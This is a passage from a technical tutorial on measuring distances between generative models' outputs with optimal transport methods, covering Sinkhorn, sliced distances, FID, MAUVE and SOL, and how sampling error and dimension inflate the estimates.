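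In the earlier example, P splits its answers evenly between 1 and 2, and R splits them evenly between 1 and 3. The inefficient plan sends the mass at 1 to 3 and the mass at 2 to 1, an average distance of 1.5. Opening the route from 1 to itself lets mass stay at 1. Each unit that stays avoids a journey of length 2, and a unit at 2 goes to 3 instead of 1, which is the same distance. The net saving is 2 per unit, and 0.5 units can switch, so the average distance falls to the minimum of 0.5.

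A loop-free set of routes between 5,000 sources and 5,000 destinations has at most 9,999 routes, so nearly all of the 25 million entries in the algorithm's final plan are zero. When the two samples are the same size, some optimal plan pairs their responses one to one, and W1 is the average distance between paired responses in that plan.

*Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (Fernandes Montesuma, Ngolè Mboula and Souloumiac, 2023) gives the running time for n points on each side as proportional to $n^3 \log n$, so doubling the samples multiplies the time by a little more than eight. Peyré adds that the number of steps can grow exponentially in contrived cases, but that the method is very efficient in practice on problems of medium size. Memory can run out before running time becomes a problem. At 8 bytes per cost, the table takes 200 megabytes for 5,000 responses per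 model and 20 gigabytes for 50,000. The answer is exact only for the samples, and the distance between the samples differs from the distance between the models.

### Sinkhorn iterations

The most common shortcut adds a penalty that favours plans in which mass spreads over many routes:

$$\min_{T} \; \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, C_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \log T_{ij}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the cost of moving mass from point i to point j, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. Entry (i, j) of the best plan is now $e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$ times one factor for its row and one for its column. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds these factors by filling a table with $e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, then rescaling every row to the right total, then every column. Rescaling the columns disturbs the row totals slightly, so the algorithm repeats both steps until both sets of totals are right. L rounds take time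 proportional to $Ln^2$, and the arithmetic suits graphics processors.

Some exact solvers also add a penalty that keeps every entry positive, but they shrink its weight, ε, towards zero as they run. Sinkhorn's algorithm usually holds ε fixed, and Peyré stresses that it then solves a different problem. A smaller ε brings the plan closer to the optimal one, but the algorithm needs more rounds, and the table entries can become too small for ordinary computer arithmetic unless the program works with their logarithms.

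With a large ε, the worse model can even get the lower score. Suppose P puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1. One model reproduces P exactly, and another always outputs 0.5. With squared distances as costs, the true squared W2 from P is 0 for the copy and 0.25 for the constant model. But the penalty makes some mass cross between 0 and 1 even when P is compared with its copy. The share that crosses is $e^{-1/\varepsilon}/(1+e^{-1/\varepsilon})$, which is 27% at ε = 1. The table gives each plan's transport cost without the penalty term, though some authors include that term.

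| ε | P to its exact copy | P to the constant model | P to the constant model, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

At ε = 1 the constant model scores better than the perfect copy, because forced spreading costs more when outputs are varied. The debiased Sinkhorn divergence in the last column corrects this by subtracting what each distribution costs against itself:

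$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q) = W_\varepsilon(P,Q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_\varepsilon(P,P) + W_\varepsilon(Q,Q)\big)$$

With debiasing, an exact copy scores 0 at every ε, but the choice of ε still matters. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues note that the divergence lies between the Wasserstein distance and MMD. With squared distances and a very large ε, it approaches the squared difference between the means, which is 0 for the constant model.

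Papers often call the version without debiasing a Wasserstein distance. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, had a small language model continue human-written biographies and compared embeddings of its continuations with embeddings of the human ones. They used W2 with an entropy penalty, and their formula does not subtract each set's distance from itself. Sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 gave the smallest distances, and 1.2 gave larger ones. A higher temperature makes outputs more varied, which this version penalises, so part of the increase at 1.2 may come from the method. This penalty can't explain the whole pattern, because the least varied setting, 0.3, did not give the smallest distance.

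### Sliced distances

Computing W1 or W2 on a line only requires sorting, so the sliced Wasserstein distance replaces a high-dimensional problem with a series of one-dimensional ones. The program picks a random direction, projects every point onto it, sorts both sets of projected values and applies the one-dimensional formula. It repeats this for L directions and averages the results (for W2, it averages the squares and takes the root at the end). For n points in d dimensions, Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues give the time as proportional to $Lnd + Ln\log n$. The method doesn't need a table of $n^2$ pairwise distances, so 50,000 responses take only a little more than ten times as long as 5,000.

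Averaged over all directions, the sliced distance is a true metric, so it is zero only for identical distributions. Its scale differs from that of W2, though, because projection onto a random direction divides a squared length by d on average. If two models' points differ only by a shift of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions, W2 is 1 and sliced W2 is 1/32, or about 0.03. Multiplying by $\sqrt{d}$ corrects the scale for pure shifts but not for other differences.

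Averaging also shrinks a difference that appears in only a few directions. The max-sliced distance uses the single direction with the largest one-dimensional distance, so it is 1 for the shift in the example. The program has to search for that direction, and with a small sample it can find one along which the two sets differ by chance.

### Averages over columns

The substitute that needs the least computation projects only onto the coordinate axes, computing a one-dimensional W1 for each feature column and averaging the results. Each column's distance is easy to interpret. The average can't exceed the joint W1 when that is based on straight-line distance, because two points are never further apart in one column than they are overall. A large average is therefore good evidence of a difference, but a small one is much weaker evidence of similarity.

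The average of the column distances misses any link between columns, as with the two policies in the earlier survey example. Suppose the first column records whether a response to a medical question gives a dose, and the second whether it includes a warning. One model produces (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often, and another produces (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally often. Both column distances are 0, but each pair from the first model is at distance 1 from each pair from the second, so the joint W1 is 1.

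The methods so far give these values for the two models:

| Method, with straight-line costs | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact W1 | 1 |
| Sinkhorn, ε = 1, transport cost only | 1 |
| Debiased Sinkhorn, ε = 1, transport costs only | 0.72 |
| Max-sliced W1 | 0.71 |
| Sliced W1 | 0.37 |
| Average of column W1 distances | 0 |

The sliced values come from the one-dimensional distance along each direction, which is the smaller of |cos θ| and |sin θ| for a direction at angle θ to the first axis. This distance is 0 along both axes, reaches 0.71 at 45° and averages 0.37.

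In single-cell research, "EMD" can refer to a column average. Chi, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Doloris*, predict how a cell's gene expression changes after a genetic alteration or drug treatment. They define EMD as the average one-dimensional distance over genes and acknowledge in an appendix that this departs from the traditional definition.

The choice of columns also changed the rankings in their results. For unseen genetic alterations, a simple linear baseline came second of six methods when they averaged over all genes, at 0.037 against 0.035 for Doloris. Over the 20 most strongly affected genes, it fell to fifth, at 0.170 against 0.079, while another method, scLambda, rose from fifth to second. Thousands of genes that hardly respond can dominate the average over all genes.

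Chi and colleagues also report the energy distance, which takes correlations between genes into account because it uses each cell's whole expression profile. It is twice the average distance between cells from different samples, minus the average distance within each sample. For the two medical models it would be 0.59. Doloris also came first on this measure, with 0.47 against 0.87 for the next best method, so its lead does not depend on ignoring those correlations.

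### The Gaussian formula and the Fréchet Inception Distance

For two Gaussian distributions, W2 has a closed formula in any number of dimensions. Researchers who compare image generators apply it to features from Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and call the result the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Heusel and colleagues introduced it in 2017. The network turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The analyst computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these numbers for the real images and for the generated ones, and then

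$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If the features are uncorrelated, the second term is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations, as in the earlier formula for bell curves. The running time grows only linearly with the number of images, plus a fixed cost for the matrix square root. FID is a squared distance, so doubling every feature multiplies it by four.

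Unlike a column average, the formula accounts for correlations. The columns have a covariance of +0.25 in one medical model and −0.25 in the other, and the formula gives 1 for the pair, which happens to equal their true squared W2.

The Gaussian formula ignores everything beyond means and covariances. A standard normal distribution and an even split between −1 and +1 both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula gives 0 for this pair, even though the first distribution peaks at 0 and the second has no probability near it. The true squared W2 is 0.40, and W1 is 0.54. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient Gaussian stand-in for a Wasserstein distance between features.

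A second problem is that estimation error inflates FID by an amount that depends on the number of images, so scores from different sample sizes are not comparable. The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and *MIND* (2026) points out that an estimate from 2,048 images or fewer is rank-deficient. With 1,000 images, the estimate assigns zero variance to at least 1,049 independent directions, even if the generator's images vary along all of them. Error in the means also raises the score. If every feature had variance 1, the term for the means alone would average 0.82 between two batches of 5,000 images from the same generator.

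The choice of network causes further problems. Inception was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) collects evidence that its features work less well on other kinds of images. On a dataset of faces, FID gave images from diffusion models (generators that start from noise and remove it step by step) worse ratings than human judges did. FID also depends on how closely the mix of ImageNet classes in the generated images matches the mix in the real ones. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* adds that the resizing method and the level of JPEG compression affect the score, and that degrading the images further can improve it.

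FID is hard to interpret at the scores the best generators now reach. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), real ImageNet validation images score 1.68 against the training images, while many recent generators score about 1.5 or less, where lower means closer. These generators probably score better than real images because they match the means and covariances of one set of training images in one network. They are still clearly worse than real images when compared using a wider range of networks. The paper proposes averaging normalised Fréchet distances over six networks, which makes the score less dependent on Inception but keeps the Gaussian assumption.

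FID remains the standard measure despite all this. *MIND* (May 2026) calls it the de facto standard, and *AdvFD* (August 2026) lists Fréchet distances among the standard tools for evaluating generated images. *AdvFD* also describes the newer practice of training generators to minimise a Fréchet distance directly. A low score from such a generator is weaker evidence of quality if the evaluation uses the same features as the training.

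*APEX* (2026) proposes a replacement based on projections. It also reviews replacements that avoid the Gaussian assumption by using MMD, with features from either Inception or CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. The Fréchet Wavelet Distance (2025) keeps the Gaussian formula but replaces the network with wavelet coefficients, which describe an image's patterns at different scales.

### Clustered embeddings and MAUVE

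Researchers have also applied the Gaussian formula to text embeddings, but the best-known score of this kind for text is MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021. MAUVE replaces the continuous space with a list of clusters, so it is not a transport distance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run each human and generated text through a language model, usually GPT-2 Large, and keep the hidden state at the last token. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes at one position in the text.
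2. Pool all the texts and group them into K clusters of nearby points.
3. Record what share of the human texts and what share of the generated texts falls in each cluster. Call these two histograms h and g.
4. For each mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, form the blend $r = \lambda h + (1-\lambda) g$ and compute $\exp(-c\,\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,r))$ and $\exp(-c\,\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,r))$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and c is a constant. Plot one against the other for all λ.

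MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve, and 1 is the best score. Blending keeps the divergences finite when the histograms don't overlap. But once texts are clustered, the distances between clusters don't affect the score. With c = 5, two samples with no cluster in common score 0.004, whether their clusters are close together or far apart.

Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, tested MAUVE while arguing for an alternative. The score for one model and dataset changed with the number of texts and the number of clusters, K. With the usual choice of one cluster for every ten texts, the score kept falling as the sample grew and had not levelled off at 5,000 texts.

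Relying on the last token also makes scores sensitive to how texts end. Cutting the final eight tokens from every text reduced the MAUVE gap between two sizes of a generator called ELF from 0.168 to 0.024, so most of the gap depended on the endings. The score between two sets of real texts barely changed (0.962 and 0.965). Using a transport distance doesn't fix this by itself. When Kornhardt and colleagues computed a sliced Wasserstein distance on last-token states, replacing ten tokens at the start of each text raised it from 0.97 to 2.55, while replacing ten at the end raised it to 23.92.

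Averaging the hidden states over all positions removes MAUVE's dependence on the ending, but the score then drops close to its minimum at low levels of corruption. Inserting a meaningless marker at 5% of word boundaries lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.47, and 10% lowered it to 0.06. At 100% it was 0.01, so the score barely distinguishes 10% corruption from total corruption.

### SOL and clouds of token states

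SOL, short for "sliced optimal transport for language", keeps the hidden states at all positions. Each text becomes a cloud of points, one per token, and each model's output becomes a collection of clouds. A full transport distance between two collections would need a ground cost for every pair of clouds, one from each collection, and each ground cost would itself be a transport distance. With 5,000 texts per side, that would mean solving 25 million transport problems before the main one, so SOL avoids them by slicing twice.

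The program first picks a random direction ξ and projects every token state onto it. Sorting the projected values within a text gives a quantile curve, $q_{x,\xi}(s)$, which rises from the text's lowest value at s = 0 to its highest at s = 1. The program then draws a random smooth function g, multiplies the curve by it and averages, which reduces the whole text x to one number:

$$z_{\xi,g}(x) = \int_0^1 q_{x,\xi}(s)\, g(s)\, ds$$

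Each collection is now a list of numbers, and sorting the two lists gives a one-dimensional W2. SOL averages the squared W2 over 1,024 directions combined with 1,024 functions, multiplies the average by the number of dimensions to undo the shrinkage from projection, and takes the square root.

The functions g capture differences that an average over tokens discards. Suppose the projected states of one text are −1 and 1, and those of another are both 0. Both texts average 0, so a constant g gives 0 for each. A function equal to −1 on the lower half of the curve and +1 on the upper half gives 1 for the first text and 0 for the second. The clouds contain no word order, but each hidden state depends on the words around it, so reordering a text still moves its points. Kornhardt and colleagues prove that the exact distance is zero only for identical collections of texts, provided the language model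 never assigns the same final state to two different texts. The proof does not cover the estimate from a finite number of slices.

Computing hidden states takes most of the running time. On one graphics card, it took 71 seconds for 5,000 texts with GPT-2 Large and 376 seconds with Dream, a larger model. The slicing took about one second with 1,024 directions and functions, and 19 seconds with the 8,192 of each used for Dream.

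#### Tests on damaged text

One test imitated mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few different outputs. Kornhardt and colleagues took two separate sets of 3,000 web texts and gradually replaced one set with copies of a single text. Generative perplexity, a common measure of how surprising generated texts are to a fixed language model, fell from 14.1 to 8.9 as the variety disappeared, which counts as an improvement. Token entropy, which measures the variety of tokens within each text, stayed at about 5.44, while SOL rose sharply. Perplexity and entropy are averages over single texts, so they do not show whether the texts differ from one another.

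Another test used news articles, with an even mix of world news and sport as the reference. SOL increased steadily as sports articles were removed from the comparison set, and as business and technology articles were added. It therefore responds both to missing content and to content absent from the reference.

They also compared SOL with a simpler sliced distance on averaged token states, to see what the second slicing adds. Shuffling selected words raised SOL to 15.8 times its value for undamaged text and the simpler distance to 10.7 times. Reordering sentences raised them to 2.6 and 2.1 times. SOL responded more strongly to nine of the ten kinds of damage. The exception was repeated and deleted passages, which raised SOL to 8.6 times and the simpler distance to 8.8 times. The simpler distance detected all ten kinds, so the second slicing increases sensitivity but doesn't reveal any new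 kind of damage.

#### Agreement with human rankings

Kornhardt and colleagues then reused human judgments from the original MAUVE study. Its participants had compared texts from eight set-ups (four sizes of GPT-2, each with two sampling methods) and chosen the more human-like, interesting or sensible text. The table gives the worst-case rank correlation between each score and the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. To find the worst case, the researchers shifted each set-up's score up or down by one standard deviation and took the lowest resulting correlation.

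| Criterion | MAUVE, GPT-2 Large | SOL, GPT-2 Large | MAUVE, Dream | SOL, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.952 |
| Interesting | 0.714 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Sensible | 0.762 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.905 |

With eight set-ups, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.024. With GPT-2 Large, SOL's advantage amounts to one or two such swaps, too little to show that it is better. With Dream, SOL has a larger advantage on two criteria and none on the third.

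These scores used texts of up to 1,024 tokens, but the participants had seen at most 256. At 256 tokens, SOL did better in eight of nine comparisons, and MAUVE did better in the other, which measured interest with the OLMo-2-1B encoder (0.786 against 0.762). The published set of texts that people had judged also seemed incomplete, so the researchers generated new texts from the same set-ups and scored those instead. All eight set-ups use GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the results may not carry over to current models, whose faults are subtler.

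The two scores often agree on simpler questions. When GPT-2 XL continued 5,000 web texts, both ranked sampling from only the most probable tokens first, unrestricted sampling second, and always choosing the most probable token third by a wide margin.

#### Limits

Like other distances between embeddings, SOL has a different scale for each encoder. Two sets of real web text are 0.20 apart with GPT-2 Large, 0.78 with OLMo-2-1B and 2.07 with Dream.

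Encoders that process text from left to right also make SOL sensitive mainly to the beginnings of texts, because an early change affects every later hidden state. With GPT-2 Large, shuffling a fifth of the tokens in the first 5% of each text raised SOL from 0.224 to 0.340, while the same change in the last 5% raised it only to 0.226. With Dream, which processes text in both directions, the two changes raised SOL from 2.49 to similar values, 4.50 and 4.62. This is a main reason Kornhardt and colleagues recommend Dream despite its longer running time.

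Encoders built for text embeddings are a poor choice here because they are trained to ignore small changes in wording. Shuffling 1% of words raised squared SOL by 46% with GPT-2 Large but by only 2% to 6% with three text-embedding encoders.

SOL also compares pooled samples. The researchers removed the prompts for the test against human rankings, and without the prompts SOL can't detect continuations that belong to other prompts.

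The choice of encoder can change which model scores better. Kornhardt and colleagues compared LDDM-U, a diffusion model for text, with a conventional model that writes one token at a time. LDDM-U was closer to real web text with GPT-2 Large as the encoder (1.01 against 1.06) and with OLMo-2-1B (6.85 against 7.45), but further away with Dream (24.2 against 22.2).

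## Allowing for sampling error in many dimensions

Two samples from the same model almost always differ, so the distance between them is above zero. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time, and an analyst collects two batches of 100 answers from it. If one batch has 53 yeses and the other has 46, W1 is 0.07, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0. Over many repetitions, W1 averages about 0.056. This average distance between independent samples from the same model is the noise floor. A distance of 0.06 between batches from two models would be no evidence that the models differ.

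Sampling error raises the computed W1 on average even when the models differ, and the dual form explains why. Let f be the scoring function with the largest gap in mean score between the two true distributions. The gap for f varies between samples, but its average is exactly the true W1. The computation uses whichever function has the largest gap in the samples, so its result is never below the gap for f and is usually above it.

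The bias is worst with a single response from each model. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, note that the squared W2 distance between two single draws from one distribution averages twice that distribution's variance. In per-prompt comparisons with one response per prompt, adding prompts therefore makes the average distance more precise but does not lower its noise floor, which requires more responses to each prompt.

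### How quickly the noise floor falls

For yes-or-no answers, the noise floor falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the number of answers in each batch, and is 0.028 when n is 400. Embeddings of free text are harder because hardly any response occurs in both samples, so nearly every response has to move to a different one. How far it moves depends on how densely n points can fill the space. If a cube of side 1 in d dimensions is divided into n equal small cubes, one for each point, each small cube has side $n^{-1/d}$. With 10,000 points, that side is 0.01 in 2 dimensions, 0.40 in 10 and 0.63 in 20.

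The noise floor falls at the same rate. If $\hat P_n$ and $\hat P'_n$ are two samples of size n from a distribution P that spreads over d dimensions, then for d of at least 3

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\hat P_n, \hat P'_n)\big] \approx C\, n^{-1/d}$$

where C depends on the distribution but not on n. Hundrieser, Staudt and Munk (2022), in *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity*, trace this rate to work by Richard Dudley in 1969.

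The formula fails in one dimension, where it gives $1/n$ but the true rate is generally $1/\sqrt{n}$. Peyré proves the rates by splitting the error by scale. At a coarse scale, one sample may have too many points in the left half of the space, and the surplus must be moved a long way. Such imbalances shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any dimension. At a fine scale, a small box may contain a point from one sample and none from the other. Correcting this takes only a short move, but in many dimensions there are many such moves. Coarse imbalances account for most of the error in one dimension, and fine ones do in three or more. In two dimensions all scales contribute, which adds a logarithmic factor to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

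Halving the error therefore multiplies the sample size by about $2^d$:

| Dimensions | Factor needed to halve the error | Starting from 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | slightly more than 4 | 4,000 to 5,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 billion |

A better estimator can't fix this in general. Peyré proves that, without further assumptions, no method for estimating a distribution from n samples has a worst-case W1 error that falls faster than $n^{-1/d}$. Hundrieser and colleagues report the same limit, up to logarithmic factors, for estimating the distance itself.

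If the densities are smooth enough, blurring each sample before computing the distance can improve the rate at which sampling error shrinks in 20 dimensions from $n^{-1/20}$ to $n^{-1/11}$, according to Peyré's analysis. But a blurred sample is a continuous distribution, and a program may need hundreds of thousands of points to represent one built from 1,000 responses.

### Intrinsic dimension

The relevant d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the points really spread, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates. If embeddings with 4,096 numbers each lie along a curve that winds through the space, the error falls as it would on a line.

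Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, use a definition based on covering. Let $N(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of sets of diameter ε that cover all but a small share of the probability. The dimension is then

$$\frac{\log N(\varepsilon)}{\log (1/\varepsilon)}$$

as ε becomes small and the share left out shrinks with it. Halving ε doubles the number of sets for a curve and quadruples it for a surface, which gives dimensions 1 and 2. Leaving out a small share of the probability stops a few stray points from raising the dimension. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which neural-network embeddings concentrate on low-dimensional structure, so the situation for text is probably much better than 4,096 dimensions would imply.

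The design of a generator can also limit the dimension. Many image generators start from a list of m random numbers and transform it into an image. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) shows that if the transformation never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, the sampling error of the images is at most L times that of the random numbers. The rate then depends on m and not on the number of pixels. But m is often 100 or more, which is far too large for this bound to be useful in practice.

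### Samples from a 20-dimensional Gaussian

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, measured the W1 that sampling error alone produces. They cite estimates that two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, have an intrinsic dimension of around 20, so they drew pairs of samples from a standard Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions. They used sample sizes from 10 to 10,000 and averaged W1 over many pairs. Both samples in a pair come from the same distribution, so the true distance is 0, but the measured distance was still far from 0 at 10,000 points.

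This follows from the geometry of the Gaussian, where two random points are 6.2 apart on average. Even among 10,000 points, the nearest one to a given point is typically about 3 away. The average distance moved under an optimal plan can't be less than the average distance from each point to its nearest counterpart.

On a plot with logarithmic axes, the averages fell close to a straight line. Stanczuk and colleagues extended this line to larger samples and estimated that an error of 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ points, and an error of 0.01 more than $10^{40}$. These exact numbers are unreliable because the line extends at least 16 orders of magnitude past the data. But at a rate of $n^{-1/20}$, every tenfold reduction in error takes $10^{20}$ times as many points, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers.

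They also tested the critic, which Wasserstein GANs train to approximate f in the dual form. For two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a linear program gave a W1 of 41.21. After 300,000 training steps, the critic's estimate was about ten times too small, even after they corrected for the steepness of its scoring function. The training loss of a Wasserstein GAN is therefore not a usable estimate of W1.

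### Why cluster centres can beat real data

With small samples, a bad model can score better than a perfect one. Stanczuk and colleagues compared random batches of CelebA faces with three fixed batches. One contained real faces, another repeated the average of all faces, and the third contained the centres from geometric k-medians clustering, which chooses k points to minimise the total distance from every image to its nearest chosen point.

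The cluster centres had the lowest average distance from the random batches (39.44), the repeated average face came next (47.91), and the real faces had the highest. A generator that produced perfect new faces would therefore have scored worse than one that always produced the same blurry average.

The 20-dimensional Gaussian shows why this happens. A random point is 4.4 from the centre on average, but 6.2 from another random point. The second distance is $\sqrt{2}$ times the first because both points deviate from the centre, in unrelated directions. With one point per sample, a model that always outputs the centre therefore scores better than a perfect model. With larger samples, the perfect model's distance shrinks because each point can be paired with a closer one, while the distance to the centre stays at 4.4. In many dimensions, the perfect model's distance shrinks slowly. Stanczuk and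 colleagues found that the centre scored better than real samples above about 15 dimensions, although this threshold must depend on the sample size.

Cluster centres do even better than a single centre because each one averages out the deviations within its own cluster. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that, of all distributions on k points, the one on the k-medians centres has the smallest W1 from the full dataset, if each centre has mass in proportion to the size of its cluster. Every image has to move to one of the k points, so the total distance moved can't be less than the sum of the distances from each image to its nearest point, and k-medians clustering minimises that sum. The proof only covers distances to the full dataset. They have only the experimental result for distances to another random batch.

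For text, the same effect could favour a model that gives bland, typical responses over one with the full variety of human writing. An analyst can check for this by scoring a held-out sample of human text the same way as the models. If a model's output scores closer to the human reference than the held-out text does, it is probably less varied than human writing rather than better.

#### The effect of comparing pixels

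Stanczuk and colleagues argue that the problem comes partly from sampling error and partly from their ground cost, the Euclidean distance between pixel values. Under this cost, a photograph can be further from a slightly altered copy of itself than from a picture of something else. Two photographs of the same person can be far apart just because the lighting differs.

They switched to the debiased Sinkhorn divergence to separate the two problems. With a penalty strength ε of 100, the divergence between two Gaussian samples was already close to 0 at 500 points. But generators trained to minimise Sinkhorn divergences between batches of faces still produced blurry images with little variety, at every ε they tried from 0.01 to 100. This supports their case against pixel costs but doesn't prove it, since training can fail for other reasons.

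The paper is therefore evidence about estimating W1 from samples and about comparing images pixel by pixel, not evidence against the earth mover's distance in general. It suggests replacing pixels with features from a neural network, as evaluations now usually do. Better features make the ground cost more meaningful, but they reduce the noise floor only if they also have a lower intrinsic dimension. Later theory has shown that some comparisons are easier than comparing two samples from the same distribution.

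### Comparisons with faster rates

#### One simple distribution, or two distant ones

Hundrieser and colleagues proved that the distribution with the lower intrinsic dimension determines how fast the error shrinks as samples are added. If one distribution has intrinsic dimension 3 and the other 20, the error in W1 falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/3}$. In their example, which uses squared distances, points on a plane have to be matched to points spread through three-dimensional space. The best plan is to project the spread-out points onto the plane, then match them within it. The projection contributes the average squared distance to the plane, which can be estimated from few samples, so only the two-dimensional matching needs many.

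If one distribution has only finitely many points, the error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. An analyst who compares a chatbot with a system that picks from fifty canned replies can therefore halve the error by collecting four times as many responses, no matter how varied the chatbot is. This result doesn't help when comparing two varied chatbots, which is more common.

Estimates of W2 also converge faster when the distributions are far apart. Hundrieser and colleagues report that if the true W2 is at least δ, and d is at least 5, the error is at most a constant times $n^{-2/d}/\delta$. In 20 dimensions, halving the error bound then takes 1,024 times as many samples, rather than about a million times as many. The more general result they cite gives no such improvement for W1.

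Sampling error distorts the measured distance less when the distributions are far apart. Papp and Sherlock show that if two distributions differ only by a shift, the squared W2 between samples is, on average, the squared noise floor plus the squared shift. Suppose the noise floor is 3. A shift of 10 gives a measured distance of about $\sqrt{109}$, or 10.4, which is only 4% too high. A shift of 1 gives $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, which is more than three times the true distance. When successive versions of a model are compared, the true distance is usually small relative to the noise floor, as in the second example.

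#### Sinkhorn divergences

Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2018) proved in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* that, with ε fixed, the sampling error of a Sinkhorn divergence falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any dimension. However, the estimate then converges to the Sinkhorn divergence rather than to the unpenalised distance. Reducing ε brings the two closer but increases the sampling error.

Genevay and colleagues also bound the gap between the penalised cost, before debiasing, and the true one. For W1 in 20 dimensions, with no two points more than 1 apart, their bound is 2.0 at ε = 0.01, which is too loose to be useful because W1 itself can't exceed 1. At ε = 0.001 it falls to 0.30. The actual gap may be much smaller than these bounds.

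Peyré works out the best compromise between the two errors for squared-distance costs. Under a conservative bound, the total error in 20 dimensions falls only as $n^{-1/56}$, which is no improvement on exact transport. *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) combines the results from two values of ε so that their leading biases cancel. This improves on the plain estimate of squared W2 in more than 8 dimensions, but the proof relies on an abstract assumption that would be hard to check.

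#### Sliced distances and MMD

The sliced W1 distance averages one-dimensional distances over random directions, so its error also falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For points within a distance R of the origin, Peyré's bound on the average error is

$$R\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}\right)$$

with samples of size n and m and L random directions. With 10,000 responses per model, it takes 2,500 directions to make the last term no larger than the other two combined.

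MMD has the same rate because it is built from average similarities between pairs of points. In *Unbalanced Optimal Transport, from Theory to Numerics*, Séjourné, Peyré and Vialard (2023) compare this to Monte Carlo integration, where the error of an average depends on the number of draws but not the dimension. They also warn that the choice of kernel strongly affects how well MMD works.

A low noise floor is useful only if the difference of interest doesn't shrink along with it. The table compares two 20-dimensional Gaussians, one shifted by a distance of 1, using 10,000 points from each. MMD uses a Gaussian kernel.

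| Measure | Noise floor | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | more than 3 | 1 |
| Sliced W1 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| MMD, kernel width 4.5 | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| MMD, kernel width 1 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The sliced distance reduces the shift from 1 to 0.18, which is still ten times its noise floor. MMD does about as well with a wide kernel. With a kernel width of 1, nearly all pairs of points have a similarity close to zero, and the shift can't be distinguished from the noise. The rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ holds for both kernels, so that rate alone does not show whether a measure can detect a given difference.

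W1 may still detect the shift despite its poor results in this table. Papp and Sherlock note that distances between samples stay close to their own average, even when that average is far from the true distance. If repeated comparisons between samples from the same model all give nearly the same value, a small rise above that value can be clear evidence of a difference. However, the analyst can't read the measured value as the size of the difference.

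### Working rules

All distances in a comparison should come from samples of equal size. In 10 dimensions, cutting both samples from 10,000 responses to 1,000 raises the noise floor by a factor of $10^{1/10}$, or 26%. A model can therefore look further from the reference only because it has fewer responses. If the sample sizes differ, the analyst can draw random subsets of the smallest size and average the distances over several draws. This multiplies the computing time, which *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) gives as a drawback of subsampling with Wasserstein distances.

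Every table of distances also needs a same-model baseline, computed with the same representation, ground cost, solver and sample size. This requires a second batch of responses from each model or, for a human corpus, a random split of the texts into two parts, each as large as the samples in the main comparison.

The baseline should vary everything the conclusion generalises over. A model that always picks its most probable next word will normally give the same responses to the same prompts, so rerunning it gives a noise floor of 0. That baseline is right for a claim about those prompts only, but for a claim about a wider class of prompts, the second batch needs new prompts from that class. Ten responses to one prompt also don't count as ten independent samples of the class.

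Plotting the distance and the baseline against n, for example at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 responses, shows whether the sample is large enough. If the distance has levelled off well above the baseline, sampling error is probably a minor concern. If the distance is still falling alongside the baseline, it reflects the sample size more than the difference between the models.

The baseline curve also gives a rough estimate of the intrinsic dimension, $d$. Doubling the sample multiplies the noise floor by $2^{-1/d}$, so a fall of 29% suggests a dimension of about 2 or less, 7% suggests 10 and 3.4% suggests 20. If the fall is 7%, halving the noise floor would take about a thousand times as many responses, so switching to a sliced distance or MMD is more realistic.

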